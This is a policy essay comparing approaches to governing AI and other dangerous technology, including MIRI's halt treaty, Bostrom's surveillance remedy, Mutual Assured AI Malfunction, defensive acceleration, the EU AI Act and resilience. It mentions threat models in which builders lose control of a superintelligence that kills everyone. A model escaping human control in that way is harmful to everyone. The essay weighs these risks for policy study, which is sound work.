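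Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* echoes the senator's fear that a few technology oligarchs will control AI, but reaches a very different conclusion about how to prevent this. People can agree that power is too concentrated and still think that giving the government half the shares would give it too much power.

A golden share could keep the veto without the financial conflict, because it lets its holder block certain decisions but pays nothing. The American government has one in US Steel and can use it to stop the company from moving production abroad or closing some of its plants. A similar share in an AI company could require the company to get approval before training or releasing a model above a set level of capability. The public could then receive its money from a separate, diversified fund. But the president exercises the veto over US Steel, and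 a president who wanted a technological lead could approve a dangerous AI project. A share meant for safety would have to belong to the independent regulator, with a court able to review the regulator's decisions.

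## How does it compare with other ways of governing dangerous technology?

The plans of 2026 differ over who should own AI companies and who should regulate them, but all of them would let the companies keep building AI. Some other people who worry about catastrophe would instead stop the most dangerous work or restrict powerful tools to very few people. Others would build defences first, rely on the market, or help society withstand attacks and accidents.

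### Wood's four futures

Technoprogressives usually define themselves against people who want technology to move more slowly or more quickly. In *Four political futures*, Wood (2015) predicted that the argument over technology's pace would replace the one between left and right, and described four camps. Technosceptics expect progress to slow down by itself. Technoconservatives expect it to continue, fear the results and want to slow it down. Technolibertarians want to speed it up and keep governments from interfering. Technoprogressives want the benefits as much as technolibertarians do, but think better politics and laws could guide technology.

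Wood rejects technoscepticism because advances in one field, such as computing, speed up work in others, such as biology. He compares the technoconservative programme to switching off the internet, which would prevent a lot of crime and abuse but also shut down commerce, news and healthcare systems. The programme would also require every company and country to agree to stop, and to trust the others to do the same.

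He cites growing inequality and the financial crisis against the technolibertarians. Alan Greenspan, a former head of the American central bank, admitted in October 2008 that he had been wrong to assume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. Companies that misjudge the risks to their owners will probably do worse with risks that fall mostly on strangers.

Wood's objections to technoconservatives work best against people who would stop all technology, but hardly anybody proposes that. Serious proposals for a halt are limited to particular kinds of research. His scheme also has no obvious place for a government that wants to develop technology as fast as possible and keep it to itself.

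### Stopping the most dangerous work

Bill Joy made the best-known early case for a halt in his Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Unlike nuclear weapons, which had come from government laboratories and needed rare materials, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were commercial technologies, and Joy feared that knowledge alone might one day be enough to cause mass destruction. Their products might also copy themselves, so one accident could spread without limit. He thought defences would come too late and could be just as dangerous. Protective nanomachines, for instance, might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. He concluded that humanity should give up certain kinds of knowledge.

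Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. Creating the weapons would take an enormous effort, after which other countries and terrorists could easily copy them. This is a good reason for a strong country to stop first, but it doesn't show that rivals will follow, and the Soviet Union did not stop.

Hughes thinks bans of this kind have never been politically feasible for technologies that also have valuable uses. A ban on work with smallpox, anthrax and Ebola would hold back vaccines and treatments, which people would badly need if someone broke the ban. Humanity also faces natural threats such as new diseases and asteroids, so giving up technology could be riskier over several decades than developing it. These objections are strong against giving up biotechnology as a whole, but weaker against a narrower ban, such as one on experiments that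 make viruses more contagious, which would still allow most vaccine research.

More recent proposals focus on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for halting its development. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, once hoped to build a friendly superintelligence first, but now wants nobody to build one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence made with present methods would probably kill everyone, even if its owners had promised to share the profits fairly. That would include the people of whichever country built it first, so every country would have an interest in stopping.

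The book's website offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as an illustration, and its writers admit that they are not policymakers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a detailed version that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first, and the main rules would be:

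- Inspectors would monitor any training run above 10^22 calculations, and the agreement would ban runs above 10^24. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25.
- Owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to monitored sites.
- Members would restrict research into more efficient chips and training methods.
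- Members could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack the project with cyber or military force.

The limits fit together fairly well. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the banned level. But with a training method ten times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in six months. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as hardware.

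The council in charge would act only by unanimous consent, so either the United States or China could block a decision. Any member could leave with a year's notice. Other countries would have to accept a good deal of control by the two strongest AI powers. MIRI's summary includes no money or technology for them in return, only a better chance of survival.

### Keeping dangerous tools in few hands

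Bostrom considers controls on people as well as research. The Next Web (2019) lists his four possible remedies for a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software watches for signs of a catastrophic crime.

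The case for mass surveillance is strongest if one person could kill billions, because the police would have to stop every attempt. A reader commenting on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for a danger of this kind. In a passage quoted there, Bostrom says the case for surveillance and global governance is stronger the more probable his hypothesis is.

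Even software that raised only one false alarm a day for every million people would flag about 8,000 innocent people a day worldwide. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, present Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where an uncritical approach to security can lead. A government that ran such a surveillance system would also have an ideal tool for making its rule permanent. Technoprogressives want stronger global governance too, but they would need some way for the public to oversee the people running the surveillance.

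Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on rival states instead of a single authority. They expect any attempt to dominate the world with AI to alarm other powers, because it would threaten their independence if it succeeded and threaten everyone if its builders lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with spying and hidden interference and moving on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction.

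Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on a treaty or trust. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would fear that the other was working in secret. They also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences, and chips could estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if they were in the wrong country.

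This deterrence could fail if a state hid its project, or if spies mistook a harmless project for an attempt at domination. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to prevent such mistakes, and suggest building large data centres far from cities in case of attack. Sabotage works best while advanced AI depends on a few huge sites. If small sites were enough, rivals would have to find and disable many more.

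Hendrycks and colleagues come surprisingly close to technoprogressivism on sharing the gains. They too worry that a government could stop the payments, so they suggest giving each citizen a digital key to a portion of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. Citizens could then withhold computing power as workers now withhold labour. If their keys controlled 40 percent of a country's supply and a quarter of the holders refused to lease, a tenth of the supply would sit idle. That would give citizens leverage, provided the government couldn't cancel the keys.

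### Building the defences first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Bostrom introduced the term because he doubted governments could completely ban a profitable technology but thought they could influence which technologies arrived first. The order matters because a vaccine ready before an outbreak can prevent most of the deaths.

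Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. Like door locks, bans can be worth having even if they don't stop the most determined people. Public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them more expensive to develop.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A missile shield gives a country more freedom to attack first, because it can block retaliation. A vaccine could protect an attacker's own side in a biological war. Bostrom originally recommended getting superintelligence early because it might reduce other risks, such as those from nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now call that defensive. Nielsen recommends that independent people from different backgrounds regularly reassess which technologies are defensive. He also notes that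 the approach moves power towards technical experts, which gives technoprogressives a good reason to want the public involved in choosing what to build first.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. The "d" also stands for decentralisation and democracy. He prefers defences that don't need an authority to decide who is trustworthy, such as clean indoor air and software that resists attack. In January 2025, he added an emergency measure that would let the world cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies renewed their permission every week.

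People may buy too little protection if they have to pay for it themselves. Suppose cleaner air costs a building's owner $100 per occupant, and is worth $60 to the occupants and $90 to other people who avoid infection. The total benefit is $150, but an owner who considers only the occupants won't pay. A public grant of $40 would cover the difference. Technoprogressives could fund the grant by taxing dangerous industries, as Hughes wants.

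Some dangers may have no defence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap, easy method that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. He thinks people will probably find such recipes one day if institutions stay as they are, and that some might be extremely difficult to defend against. In those cases, only stopping the research would help.

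### Leaving it to the market

People who want faster progress can point to the deaths that delay would allow. About 60 million people die every year. If new technology could eventually prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 30 million lives. To save as many living people, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. Somebody who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent might easily believe that a year of safety research could achieve this, but somebody who puts it at one in a thousand could not. If future generations are counted too, a much smaller reduction would justify the delay.

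Faster research might improve safety. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 10 years and its antidote in 15. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in 5 and 7.5 years, so the dangerous period would shrink from 5 years to 2.5. With a 2 percent chance of catastrophe per year during that period, the total risk would fall from 9.6 to 4.9 percent. This assumes that an antidote exists and that people can deploy it twice as fast, but vaccine factories, hospitals and parliaments may not speed up when laboratories do.

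Technolibertarians also expect markets to spread the benefits. Wood concedes they have a point about falling prices, since smartphone ownership in the United States rose from 18 percent in 2009 to 64 percent in 2014. But new medicines may spread less widely. Wood quotes the chief executive of the drugmaker Bayer as saying of one medicine, "We developed it for western patients who can afford it."

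Hughes agrees with technolibertarians that relinquishment won't work. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to Joy published on Extropy.org, had also called it unrealistic. But Hughes denies that unregulated markets produce the fastest progress. He argues that most twentieth-century innovation happened in large university, corporate and military laboratories, which worked under regulation. He also believes markets won't pay for prevention, except in the case of antivirus software, which he thinks could be a model for dealing with dangerous AI. People buy it because they encounter computer viruses all the time, but they have no similar experience of extinction to make them pay for preventing it.

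Even Adam Smith accepted limits on the market where one person's choice endangered others. In a passage Wood takes from John Cassidy's *How Markets Fail*, Smith defends laws that require walls between adjoining houses to stop fires from spreading. An owner who leaves out the wall saves money, and the neighbours bear part of the risk. Courts can sometimes correct this by making the owner pay for the damage, but they could not do so after human extinction.

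### Rules for companies and resilience for everyone else

The European Union already has some of the powers that technoprogressives want. Under its AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations normally has to test it for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, order the developer to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

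These powers come from elected governments and apply to foreign companies that want European customers. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and it doesn't cover military AI. A dangerous model used only in its developer's laboratory could therefore escape most of the rules. The Act also does nothing to share AI profits, so technoprogressives would have to add that themselves.

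Regulators can also focus on limiting the damage when something goes wrong, an approach called resilience. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, and fear that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do more harm than good.

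In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions keep AI capabilities from spreading for only a few months, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. To gain more time, governments would have to control which models people could publish, and later perhaps what research they could share. Kapoor and Narayanan compare such controls to American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. Officials feared that encryption would help criminals, but it became the basis of online banking and shopping.

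Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience is software security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids, along with rewards for people who report flaws. For biology, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because an attacker needs much more than information.

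They admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work this requires. Resilience is much better suited to disasters that leave survivors to rebuild, though it could help prevent extinction by stopping an attack from spreading. If superintelligence arrived in a few years, as Yudkowsky fears, decades of gradual adaptation would be too slow.

### The six approaches compared

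| Approach | Main danger | Who enforces it | Who gains | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technoprogressivism | Reckless or captured technology | Democratic regulators, eventually global ones | The wider public | Nobody builds strong enough regulators |
| Halt | Technology nobody can control | Treaty members, starting with the US and China | Everyone, if the danger is real | Secret work or withdrawal |
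| Restriction and deterrence | Terrorists and bids for domination | Police, export controls and rival states | Existing powers and approved users | Tyranny, leaks or war |
| Defence first | Attack arriving before protection | Mostly funders, sometimes governments | Anyone who gets the defences | Wrong guesses, or no possible defence |
| Market acceleration | Stagnation and overpowerful governments | Customers, insurers and courts | Companies first, then buyers | Nobody pays to protect strangers |
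| Regulation with resilience | Misuse and accidents society can survive | Existing regulators and public bodies | Users and better-protected institutions | Weak government or an unrecoverable disaster |

### Who gets a model that finds software flaws?

Suppose a laboratory builds a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, as Anthropic's Mythos did in 2026. It finds 10,000 flaws, and each fix costs $5,000 to write, or $50 million in total. Then 200,000 hospitals, schools, utilities and town councils must each spend $10,000 to install the fixes, which comes to $2 billion. In five months, another developer will release a similar model that anyone can download. These figures are invented, but installing the fixes could easily cost more than writing them.

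Under MIRI's agreement, the laboratory probably couldn't have trained the model. This would keep it from attackers, but the flaws would remain, and people with older tools could still find them. The agreement would allow some specialised training for narrow safety purposes, though a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Supporters of restriction would give the model to vetted defenders, and intelligence agencies would probably want it too. Buterin's approach would favour defenders at first, then spread the tools and fixes as widely as possible. In a free market, anyone who could pay would get the model. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short restriction might help, but would put more effort into protecting hospitals and schools. Technoprogressives would probably want supervised access that treats a hospital in a poor country as fairly as a bank in New York.

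The approaches also differ in who would make the decision. In a free market, the company would decide alone, and under a policy of restriction it would decide together with its government. MIRI would leave the decision to an international body under American and Chinese control. In Europe, the developer would decide first, and the Commission could overrule it once the model was on the market. People who wanted to build defences first would have to decide whether a flaw-finder counted as a defence, when it's plainly both a defence and a weapon. Technoprogressives would prefer a public body that included people who depend on the software, which is fairer but could be slow. If the body took two months to decide, defenders would lose 40 percent of their five-month head start, so it would need to agree on rules in advance.

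The approaches differ most over who pays for the repairs. A halt includes no repair programme. Under restriction, large software companies would probably write the fixes, but nobody would be obliged to pay the $2 billion to install them. In a free market, a bank would pay to protect itself and a small town council might not, which could leave the town's water supply exposed. Supporters of defensive technology would seek grants from governments and philanthropists. Resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider an advantage, so taxpayers and the organisations themselves would pay.

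Hughes's tax on companies that profit from dangerous technology is the clearest technoprogressive contribution. If AI companies had combined sales of $200 billion, a 1 percent tax on those sales would raise $2 billion, nearly the whole repair bill. Hospitals could receive money and engineers without receiving the model. A single country could introduce the tax without waiting for a global regulator, although companies might threaten to leave.

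### Which approaches can people combine?

Sharing the gains is compatible with a halt. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes to share the benefits of safe AI worldwide but hold back the most powerful systems until experts and policymakers are confident they are safe. This would give countries something in return for stopping, which MIRI's summary does not offer. Medical research and other narrow uses of AI could continue, so technoprogressives could support such a treaty without rejecting progress. But Hughes would have to give up, at least for a while, his hope that governments will speed up the development of AGI.

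Sharing fits even better with defensive technology. Vaccines, clean air and software fixes often protect people more when their neighbours have them too, and sharing them spreads few new weapons. A fund for these could attract people who otherwise disagree, including technolibertarians who object to controls on research.

Restricting a technology can also leave room for sharing its benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that rival states will eventually move from a standoff to slow, jointly supervised work on superintelligence, and negotiate how to share the benefits. Their keys to computing power could even work under MIRI's rules, because citizens could own a share of chips that stayed in a monitored building. The operator would have to stop citizens from using them for forbidden training.

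Open access is much harder to combine with restriction, since nobody can recall published weights. MIRI would also restrict research into training AI across many scattered computers, which people would need to build advanced models outside the control of large companies. Buterin's wish for decentralised defences conflicts with the surveillance Bostrom describes for a similar reason. Deterrence and treaties are also hard to combine. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections, but a state might refuse to show its data centres to people who were planning how to disable them.

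Safety and fair access can also conflict within one product. To protect its patents, the seed company Monsanto once explored selling only genetically engineered seed that grew into sterile plants. Environmentalists condemned the idea. Hughes defends these seeds as the best way to stop engineered genes from spreading into the wild, but farmers would have had to buy new seed every year. A government that cared about both safety and fairness could have required the sterile seed and subsidized it for poor farmers.
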